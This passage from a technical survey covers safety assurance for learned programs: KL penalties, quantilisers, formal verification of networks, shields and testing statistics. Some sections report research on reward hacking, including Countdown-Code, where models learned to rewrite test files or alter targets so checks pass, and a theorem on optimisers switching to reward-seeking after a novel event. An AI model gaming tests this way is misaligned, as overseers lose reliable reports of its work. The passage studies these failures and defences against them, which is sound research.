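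*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the idea to reward hacking and concludes that the penalty ensures a low rate of hacking only if the reference rarely hacks and the divergence is small. The penalty can't distinguish a hack from an honest answer that is equally likely under the reference.

Occasional huge errors in the reward are particularly hard to contain. Suppose the imitator gives a certain response once in a billion runs. Raising its probability to 1% increases the KL divergence from the imitator by only about 0.15 nats. If the reward model overrates that response by 10,000 units, the average score rises by 100 with almost no penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that KL penalties do not mitigate reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough to ignore.

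An explicit penalty may also have little advantage over stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, at the same divergence, the penalty gave a higher proxy reward than early stopping but no more true reward. The event bound depends only on the finished program's divergence, so developers should measure that divergence whichever method they use.

### Sampling from the imitator's best actions

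In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter way to combine the methods, called a quantiliser. It ranks the imitator's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to the imitator's probabilities. With $q=0.1$, a developer could approximate this by drawing 1,000 responses from the imitator, keeping the 100 that score highest, and choosing one at random.

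The top fraction has total probability $q$ under the imitator, so choosing only from it multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. With $q = 0.1$, an event that happens in one in a million of the imitator's choices happens in at most one in 100,000 of the quantiliser's. The quantiliser's divergence from the imitator is $\log(1/q)$, or 2.3 nats, but another program with the same divergence could cause the event about 20% of the time. This is because a limit on divergence constrains the logarithm of the probability ratio only on average, whereas a quantiliser limits the ratio for every action.

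The same factor limits harm. The expected harm from a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ is at most 10 times the imitator's, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked. No other strategy with this limit on expected harm gets a higher expected reward.

This protection also limits improvement. If the imitator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the same quantiliser solves it at most once in 100. Repeated decisions weaken the protection, since six separate choices at $q=0.1$ can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by a million. Ranking complete plans avoids this but requires generating and scoring whole plans. MIRI also notes that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

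Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the written reward leaves something out. If the omitted part can only lower performance, and the demonstrators lose $c$ to it on average, a quantiliser loses at most $c/q$. For example, if the demonstrators lose 0.02 units and $q$ is 0.1, the quantiliser loses at most 0.2. But if the omitted part can be any size and either sign, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

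Carey tested this on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards without falling, but the reward measured only how far it leaned. The reward optimisers exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed them. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the only one that met the theorem's condition.

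The likely reason is that Carey's quantilisers were themselves clones, trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations. The theorem assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, and a clone's copying errors can break the $1/q$ limit. These clones also had less training data, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

### An imitator that rules nothing out

Both kinds of limit depend on the imitator's probability of a bad event. Cohen and colleagues argue that this probability can be much higher than the demonstrator's in unfamiliar situations, because a careful predictor doesn't rule out behaviour just because the demonstrations don't include it.

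For example, suppose the demonstrator never takes some action, the imitator takes it once in a million times, and the final program behaves exactly like the imitator. The final program's divergence from the imitator is zero. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator, which training on demonstrations makes small, is about a millionth of a nat. But the final program's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

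Their main theorem concerns the idealised predictor from the dispute over very capable imitators, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The predictor has watched people act and now serves as $\pi_0$. The proof considers the first time some event $E$ happens:

1. Take any program that explains the human actions so far. Write a variant that behaves the same way until $E$ happens, and then pursues as much reward as it can.
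2. The variant needs only $\Delta$ extra bits of code, so its initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
3. Since $E$ has never happened before, the original and the variant have made identical predictions, and the recordings can't change their relative weight.
4. Adding up over all the originals, the imitator gives reward-seeking behaviour a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ once $E$ happens. A program that switches to this behaviour completely therefore diverges by at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats.

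The number of extra bits is

$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something. $U$ is the reward function, $v$ is a target just below the best achievable reward, and $\xi(h)$ is the imitator's probability for the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for searching through plans. A simple reward and a simple event keep $\Delta$ small.

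The number of future steps does not appear in the formula because the optimiser's switch adds to the divergence only once. Cohen and colleagues call $d$ small but give no figure for it. Even if $\Delta$ were 1,000 bits (125 characters of code), the switch would add 693 nats, or 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions, so a developer who monitored the average divergence per action would hardly notice it.

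More demonstrations help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An optimiser could imitate people until such an event occurs, and save its permitted departure from the demonstrations for afterwards.

The theorem proves that a high-reward program exists within the limit, and that program is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find the program, or that a real network gives simple behaviour as much weight as the idealised predictor does.

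### Paying once for silence

To check whether real models share this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference for the teacher. A separate model rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies, with an empty reply counting as neutral and earning 0.5. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from the reference at 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 word fragments, rather than using an ordinary penalty.

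With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to make the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and continuing the silence used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent silenced the teacher only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases, and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

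Doubling the length of the conversations without changing the total divergence budget halved the divergence allowed per fragment. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A limit per fragment would therefore have been misleading here.

Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent. If so, the 10-nat agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the imitator, as the theory predicts. But they didn't count such conversations, and the reward favoured silence unusually strongly. The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser can adopt a simple, unusual pattern of behaviour while diverging little from the imitator. It does not test whether a capable agent would do something dangerous in the same way.

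### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in an earlier paper. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. For example, three models of the server's engineer might predict her next choice as follows.

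| | 1 second | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Third model | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.6, so the imitator asks the engineer what to do with the remaining probability of 0.4.

If the set includes the true model of the demonstrator, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A program within $k$ nats of the imitator is then also within $k$ nats of the demonstrator, and can never do anything the demonstrator would never do. A low enough threshold for including models keeps the true one in the set with high probability at all times. The guarantee is weaker for things people do rarely, because at 1 nat the event bound allows the probability of a one-in-a-million human action to reach 12%.

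Someone has to be available to answer, or the program must be able to stop safely. The theory limits the number of questions, since the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. But a probability of $t^{-0.34}$ at step $t$ would satisfy this and lead to about 14,000 questions in the first million steps. A lower threshold makes it safer to assume that the true model is in the set, but it also admits more models that disagree, so the program asks more questions.

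The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that keeping a program this close to what people do could limit how far it surpasses them.

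### Hacks hidden in the demonstrations

An imitator can also give bad behaviour too much weight because somebody demonstrated it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model that has imitated such examples is then trained on reward. In each task, the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, using every given number once. It can edit both the file containing its solution and the file that tests it. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate check, which is not used in training, determines whether the arithmetic solves the original puzzle. A hack is a submission that passes the test but fails this check.

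For demonstrations, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being asked. The filter couldn't remove them because a successful hack passes the test by definition.

The researchers first trained eight open-weight models by reinforcement learning without these demonstrations. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did so in about 60% of its final answers. They then fine-tuned models on the demonstrations before the same reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of hacks after both stages for five models that hadn't learned to hack from reward alone. HumanEval and LeetCode are sets of ordinary programming problems, and a dash means the researchers did not test the model on them.

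| Model | Countdown-Code | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | over 96 | 38 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | over 96 | 17 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | under 20 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | under 20 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | near 0 | – | – |

Right after fine-tuning, the models still hacked almost none of the puzzles, so a test at that stage would have missed the problem. The demonstrations also seem to have taught a particular method of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from reward alone, instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

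A higher share of hacks made some resistant models vulnerable. When Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time in all three cases, though it took longer to get there when the share was lower.

The penalised optimum would not normally amplify hacks this much. On any one puzzle, it preserves the imitator's ratio between the probabilities of two responses that earn the same reward. If hacks make up 1.2% of the imitator's passing answers to a puzzle, they also make up 1.2% of the optimum's. Hacks could still become the majority on puzzles the imitator can hardly ever solve honestly, but this is unlikely to explain a rate of 96%, because a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on clean demonstrations eventually solved about 78% of puzzles. The published training settings don't list a KL coefficient.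 The experiment therefore tests the usual order of training and provides little evidence about how well a strong penalty would have worked. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty nearly eliminated hacking.

The hacking also transferred to other coding tasks, but to a smaller extent. On HumanEval, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages, and that of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% to 41%. These percentages cover only solutions that passed the visible tests. Another language model judged which solutions were hacks, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial. The models usually wrote the expected answers directly into their code instead of rewriting the test, so the transfer was not limited to one specific trick. However, the HumanEval prompts used the same two-file format and also stated that only a passing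 test would earn a reward, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that look different.

Removing the hacks from the demonstrations before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, and honest success was higher than with any other remedy. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced hacking, but the stricter version cut honest success to zero. Lowering the reward for detected hacks preserved honest performance and reduced the hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Cleaning the data requires a reliable check of each demonstration only once, while lowering the reward requires a check of every training attempt. Here, simply comparing the files before and after each attempt was enough to detect tampering.

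## Proving properties of the finished program

A verifier is software that takes a finished decision-making program and a precise statement about it, and tries to prove that the statement holds in every case it covers. The verifier doesn't use the demonstrations, the reward or the learning algorithm. The training method still matters, because it affects which statements a developer can write down and try to prove.

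### Checking a single decision

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) treats verifying a neural network as an optimisation problem. The user specifies a set of inputs and a function of the output that is positive whenever the output is acceptable. The verifier looks for the input in the set that makes this function smallest. If the smallest value is positive, the property holds for the whole set. If it is negative, the input that produced it is a counterexample.

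Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which calculates a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and returns $\max(0,z)$. A network with two of these units could set the server's time-out in seconds from the queue length:

$$t(q) = 1 + 0.05\max(0,\,q-60) - 0.05\max(0,\,q-100).$$

The time-out is 1 second for queues of up to 60, rises to 3 seconds at a queue of 100, and stays there. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 4 seconds for queues of up to 500.

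A fast method called interval bound propagation calculates a range for each unit separately. The first unit returns between 0 and 440 and the second between 0 and 400, so the calculated range for the time-out is −19 to 23 seconds. This range is correct but too wide to be useful, because it allows for the first unit returning 440 while the second returns 0, which no queue length can cause.

An exact method splits each unit's behaviour into two cases, off (returning 0) and on (returning $z$). With both units off, the time-out is 1 second. With only the first on, it is between 1 and 3 seconds. With both on, $q$ cancels out and the time-out is exactly 3 seconds. The second unit can't be on while the first is off, so the maximum is 3 seconds and the property holds.

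Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so two units have four combinations of states and 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty of verification to these either-or conditions, which exponentially increase the space a solver must search. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case.

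Most tools therefore use approximate bounds that are quick to calculate and always contain the true answer. One method, CROWN, puts a straight line above and below each unit's response, which keeps track of how the output depends on the input. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier can divide the input set, or consider a unit's two cases separately, and try again. A verifier that runs out of time returns "unsure", which doesn't mean the program is unsafe.

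### Following the program over many steps

Proving that each steering angle is within some range doesn't prove that a van stays on the road. For that, the verifier also needs a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a model of how each action changes the state. Closed-loop reachability analysis then works as follows:

1. Bound the actions the network could take anywhere in the current set of states.
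2. Use the model to calculate a set that contains every possible next state.
3. Check that this set doesn't overlap the unsafe states.
4. Repeat from the new set.

Everett points out that any looseness in the bounds compounds over time, because the network's outputs affect its next inputs. Suppose a van starts within 1 metre of the road's centre, and at each step the network moves it halfway back. After ten steps, it is within about 1 millimetre of the centre. But if the analysis records only that the first step moves the van by up to half a metre in either direction, it must allow for a van at 1 metre moving out to 1.5 metres. If the same looseness multiplies the bound by 1.5 at every step, it reaches 58 metres after ten steps.

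A proof of this kind normally covers a fixed number of steps. It can cover all future steps if the verifier finds a set of safe states that lead only to states in the same set.

Such a proof needs a model, which limits the programs it can cover. An engineer can write equations for a cart and pole, but a proof for ALVINN would need a model of the image its camera receives at every position on every road. Everett lists realistic perception among the open problems, along with complicated and random dynamics.

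*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes some methods that need no formal model because they check only single decisions. One of them, ProVe, splits the set of inputs until it can determine the network's choice in each piece, then calculates what share of the set violates the property. Unlike ProVe, statistical model checking doesn't need access to the network's weights, but it needs a formal model in which to run the program many times, and it gives statistical evidence instead of a proof.

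### Staying within a tolerance of a safe controller

If the developer of an imitator already knows that its demonstrator is safe, they can try to prove that the imitator is close enough to the demonstrator to be safe as well.

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) did this for model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the system to plan several actions ahead, and picks the plan that best meets its objective within limits on the state and the actions. It carries out the first action, then plans again from the new state. Planning at every step can take too long on a fast system with a cheap processor, so Hertneck and colleagues trained a network to copy the controller's choices.

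Before training, they choose a tolerance $\eta$ and design an MPC controller that remains safe even if every action is wrong by up to $\eta$. To leave room for these errors, the controller must keep step $k$ of its plan within a fraction $1-\epsilon_k$ of the permitted range, where

$$\epsilon_k = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\eta$, and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the system can recover from deviations faster. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\sqrt\rho = 0.9$, the tenth step of the plan must stay within 87% of the permitted range.

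Their theorem then treats the network's error as a disturbance that the controller can tolerate. If the network differs from the controller by at most $\eta$ in every state it reaches, the system stays within all its limits and settles near its target. This bound applies to the largest error in any of these states, so a small average error on held-out data isn't enough.

### A confidence bound on closeness

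Hertneck and colleagues test the network in simulation rather than proving that it is within the tolerance everywhere. They draw $p$ starting states at random and simulate the network in control from each one. Each run ends when the system is close enough to the target for a simpler controller to take over, one already proved safe in that region. A run passes if the network is within $\eta$ of the MPC controller at every state along the way. Because the network determines these states, the check also covers the unfamiliar situations that compounding error can produce.

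Let $\tilde\mu$ be the share of runs that pass, and $\mu$ the probability that a new run would pass. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu \;\ge\; \tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}.$$

To be 99% confident that at least 99% of runs would pass, a developer needs about 26,500 simulated runs if all of them pass, or about 106,000 if one in 200 fails. If none fail, an exact calculation requires only 459 runs, but it still requires about 4.6 million to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

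A failed run here is one the theorem doesn't cover, even if it was safe, so the share of safe runs may be higher than the bound suggests. But the result assumes that the simulation's model is correct and that the system in use will start from the same distribution of states as in the simulation.

If the validation doesn't succeed, Hertneck and colleagues increase the number of runs and try again, up to a maximum. The 1% chance of error then has to cover all the attempts together, as with repeated off-policy tests.

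Later work tries to avoid or improve this check. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training around a chosen error bound, so that its theorem replaces the check after training. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes an extension of the statistical method with a less conservative test, which considers the copying error and errors in the model together.

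### Aircraft advice copied from a table

A program trained directly on reward has no safe controller to be compared with, and a proof about its score would cover only the reward as written. Someone therefore has to state the safety properties separately.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, combines reward optimisation with copying. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and used optimisation to calculate a table of scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden ReLU units, to reproduce its scores.

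*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could verify these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), Reluplex solves the linear parts of the network first and deals with the ReLU conditions only as needed. It often skips many of the either-or cases, which cause most of the difficulty.

The properties came from knowledge of how aircraft should behave, and each applied to a specified range of distances, angles and speeds. The results included:

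- **Proved for all 42 networks tested:** if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict".
- **Proved for one network:** if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.
- **False for one network:** if the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network advises either the same turn or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample.
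- **Not settled for one network:** if the aircraft are far apart vertically, the network never advises a strong turn. Reluplex ran out of time.

None of these properties compares a network with the table it copied. Each also concerns a single piece of advice, so proving them doesn't show that two aircraft following the advice would never collide. That would take a closed-loop analysis with a model of how both aircraft move.

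### Copying a network into a decision tree

Another way to make verification easier is to copy a reward-trained network into a simpler kind of program. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, introduces VIPER, which copies a network into a decision tree. VIPER is a version of DAgger in which the network acts as the demonstrator.

VIPER also uses the network's estimates of future reward to weight each state by how much reward the worst action there would lose, so the tree learns mainly from states where mistakes are serious. In Atari Pong, a table-tennis video game, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967.

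The table lists what Bastani and colleagues proved. Toy Pong is a simplified game in which a paddle keeps a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen, and cart-pole is the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

| Tree | Demonstrator | Property proved | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, 31 nodes before repair | Reward-trained network | The ball never gets past the paddle, if it starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed between 1 and 2 | Exact rules of the game |
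| Cart-pole, 3 nodes | Reward-trained network | The pole stays close enough to upright for the first 10 steps | Linear approximation |
| Cart-pole, 3 nodes | Conventional controller | The system returns to its balanced state from any state within 0.03 of it | Fifth-degree polynomial approximation |
| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | Reward-trained network | At five states, small changes to the inputs don't change the action | None |

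The toy Pong proof holds for games of any length because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, and the same argument then applies again.

This proof failed at first, even though the tree had played perfectly in trials. The verifier found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss the ball. The proof succeeded after Bastani and colleagues either added a node to the tree or lengthened the paddle. The original network didn't have this particular fault, so the copying had introduced it.

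Cart-pole shows why reward is a poor substitute for a stated property. The reward-trained network and the tree learned from it both earned a perfect reward, but neither was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall below a certain height. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to train it to copy a conventional controller that already had a stability guarantee near the balanced state.

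The Atari result is the narrowest of the four. It establishes that the tree doesn't react to small changes at five states, which is little evidence of whether it wins. Verifying the tree took under 3 seconds for each state, while Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds to verify a neural network at four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

### Training a program that a verifier can handle

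A safe network may still be impossible to verify in practice because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett therefore ran the verifier during training and penalised loose bounds (*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, 2025). They trained two controllers that drove a simulated vehicle almost identically, but the one trained with the larger penalty had much tighter bounds. In another test, the set of states the vehicle could reach after 23 steps lay inside the set for 22 steps, which proved that the vehicle would stay near its goal indefinitely.

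Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, combine this idea with training on reward. They start from a reward-trained controller and try to prove it safe for one step, then two, and so on. Whenever the bounds on the states it can reach overlap the unsafe states, a penalty in the training objective pushes the bounds away. The method also records starting regions that came close to failing, so that later training doesn't undo earlier proofs. If some starting states remain unverified, it trains additional controllers for them.

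The table compares their method with the best result from five other methods for safe reinforcement learning. The step count is the number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every starting state.

| Task | Steps, verified training | Steps, best other method | Reward, verified training | Reward, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
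| Drone in 2D, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in 2D, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in 3D | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Lane following had the longest proof but lost the most reward. Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million starting states for each task and found no violations over 500 steps, which is strong statistical evidence for the steps the proofs don't cover. However, the proofs and the samples use a neural network as the model of the vehicle or drone, so an assurance case for a real drone would need separate evidence that the model is accurate enough.

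### Blocking unsafe actions during use

Developers can add a shield that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that are unsafe, instead of proving that the program never chooses an unsafe action. The shield has to look ahead and intervene while there is still a way to stay safe, because once a car is about to hit a wall at full speed, no action can prevent the crash.

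Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, tested such a filter on a simulated racing car. For each proposed action, the filter predicts the car's path if it took that action and then braked while steering towards the centre of the track. If that path leaves a slightly narrowed version of the track within 15 steps, the filter searches for the closest action that passes the same test.

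The expert controller broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 runs without the filter and in none with it. The filter increased its average lap time only from 5.171 to 5.219 seconds. At 95% confidence, 120 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 2.5%, so the case for the filter also depends on whether its predictions are correct.

Cao and Borrelli then trained imitators and ran them without a filter. Clones of the unfiltered expert broke the limits in 55 of 360 runs, and clones of the filtered expert did so in 24 of 360. Copying safe behaviour therefore reduced violations but didn't transfer the filter's protection. A new training method, which alternates between imitating the expert and moving the network's actions towards safe ones, reduced violations to 7 of 720 runs, also without a filter. Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter in use as a fallback.

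A shield can also affect how well an imitator copies its demonstrator. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) studies a shield for imitated driving that allows an action only if a fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, would remain safe whatever the other drivers did, within assumed limits. The paper proves that the imitation error grows linearly with the horizon if the shield is present during training, but can grow quadratically if developers add it afterwards, because the added shield can push the program into situations it has never learned to handle.

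Their shield checks a limited number of actions and extends the result to similar ones. Suppose an action leaves at least 2 metres of clearance in the worst case, and that clearance changes by at most 4 metres per degree of steering. Every steering angle within half a degree of the original is then safe too.

A shield's guarantee depends on the model used for prediction, the limits assumed for other people's behaviour, and whether a safe fallback is available at the start. It applies regardless of how the program inside the shield learned, and even while that program is still learning.

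### What size of network can tools handle?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest competition between verification tools. Its benchmarks range from the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 hidden units each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. They also include a vision transformer, which processes images using the same general design as a language model. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, builds on CROWN's straight-line bounds and splits the problem into cases where necessary.

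The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Verifying an image classifier typically means checking whether small changes to one image could alter the answer. Most units stay on or stay off throughout such a small set of inputs, so few need to be split into separate on and off cases. A controller has to be safe over a much larger set of states and for many steps. The controllers that Chaudhury and colleagues verified had only three hidden layers of 16 to 48 units each.

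The competition also shows that a verifier's answer needs some scrutiny. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Rounding errors complicate this check, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic while a computer runs the network with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary may count as a violation on one computer and not on another.

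The competition's new language for writing properties could help with imitators because, unlike the old one, it can refer to more than one network. A developer could ask whether a small network's output stays within 0.1 of the output of the larger network it copied, for every input in a set.

These tools are much further from being able to verify language models. Even gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small one, has about 21 billion weights, roughly 150 times as many as VGG-16. At 16 bits per weight, it would need 42 gigabytes of memory, but the largest graphics card available in the competition had 24. Generating a response of 1,000 word fragments also involves a closed loop of 1,000 decisions.

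Even with a much faster verifier, someone would have to write the property down as a formula. "The other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as limits on a few numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the answer is misleading". The number of possible inputs is also a problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of only ten fragments, and a proof about small changes to one prompt would cover almost none of the others.

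Developers can still verify the ordinary code that surrounds a language model. If they prove that an access-control program never lets an agent write to the files used to grade its work, the agent can't change those files, whatever it learned in training. But the proof would not cover what the agent writes in its answers.

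## Testing before release

Developers rely mainly on tests because most learned programs are too large for a verifier to check, or act in surroundings that nobody can model exactly. The obvious tests, comparing an imitator's choices with held-out recordings and measuring a reward optimiser's reward, do not show whether the program does its job.

### Prediction error and task success

*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives a minimal example from Frozen Lake, a game in which a character crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. Suppose a clone matches its expert on every square except one, where it steps into a hole. On a grid of 64 squares, its accuracy is over 98%, but if every route crosses that square, the clone never reaches the goal.

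In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared validation loss (the training objective calculated on held-out demonstrations) with success rate for programs controlling simulated robot arms. They saved each program at 40 points during training and tried every saved version 50 times. On a task that required fitting a square nut over a rod, the best version succeeded in 80.7% of attempts, and the version with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On a task where two arms had to pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. They held back 30% of the demonstrations in these runs instead of the usual 10%, so a shortage of held-out data probably didn't cause the gap. The loss reached its lowest point early in training, and success often kept improving while the loss rose.

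*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares held-out error with success on a real, low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The study covers four kinds of imitator trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, with 930 attempts by 82 finished programs. Within each kind, programs with lower held-out error succeeded more often. But the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well, and among programs trained on the same demonstrations, held-out error did not predict which would do better.

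Across different kinds of policy, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. A diffusion policy had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this mismatch comes from the scoring, because Cowling compared the diffusion policy's next 24 actions with the demonstrator's but used the next 100 for another kind, and later actions are harder to predict. Two larger pretrained models, SmolVLA and π0.5, allow a fairer comparison because Cowling scored both over the same 50 actions. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%.

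Nearly all of that gap came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. Once the arm had started, the two models succeeded 71% and 73% of the time. The diffusion policy failed to start in 96% of its attempts. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this fault, because the demonstrator always moved the arm. They do include the pause before the first movement, but staying still is correct then, so a program that never starts gets those moments right. Removing the pauses from the training data raised the diffusion policy's success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while its held-out error got slightly worse.

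Lighting also affected the results. Cowling ran the trials in dimmer light than the recordings were made in. The same diffusion programs started in 16 of 50 attempts in brighter light but in only 2 of 50 in dim light. Held-out recordings made under the training conditions can't show the effect of such a change either.

A diffusion policy's loss can rise while the error in its actions falls. The loss measures the network's error in repairing demonstrations corrupted with random noise, averaged over all noise levels. As training went on, this loss rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its first recorded value, but with 200 demonstrations the error in the actions fell by 29%. The loss was lowest a tenth of the way through training, so a developer using it to decide when to stop would have stopped there.

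These results all come from one task on one arm, so the exact figures may not hold for other tasks or arms. Held-out error is still useful for finding broken training runs and deciding when to stop training. It also predicted SmolVLA's success well in attempts where the arm moved, but developers can't know whether the arm will move without running the robot.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a program fails with probability $p$ on each trial, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this falls to 0.05, which gives

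$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a program completes a hundred trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or nearly six years of continuous work for a robot that needs a minute per trial. A single failure raises the upper limit after $n$ trials from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials.

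This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions of use and that the program doesn't change. Retraining the program resets the count to zero. Repeating the same few situations doesn't help much, since a million runs from ten starting positions mostly show how the program behaves from those ten.

Developers must also choose the program before running the trials that support the claim. Suppose 40 saved versions all have a true success rate of 75%, and a developer tries each one 50 times. The best score will be about 88% by luck alone. This kind of luck probably raised Mandlekar and colleagues' figures for the best version somewhat, but by far too little to explain a gap of 78 percentage points.

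### Comparing two programs

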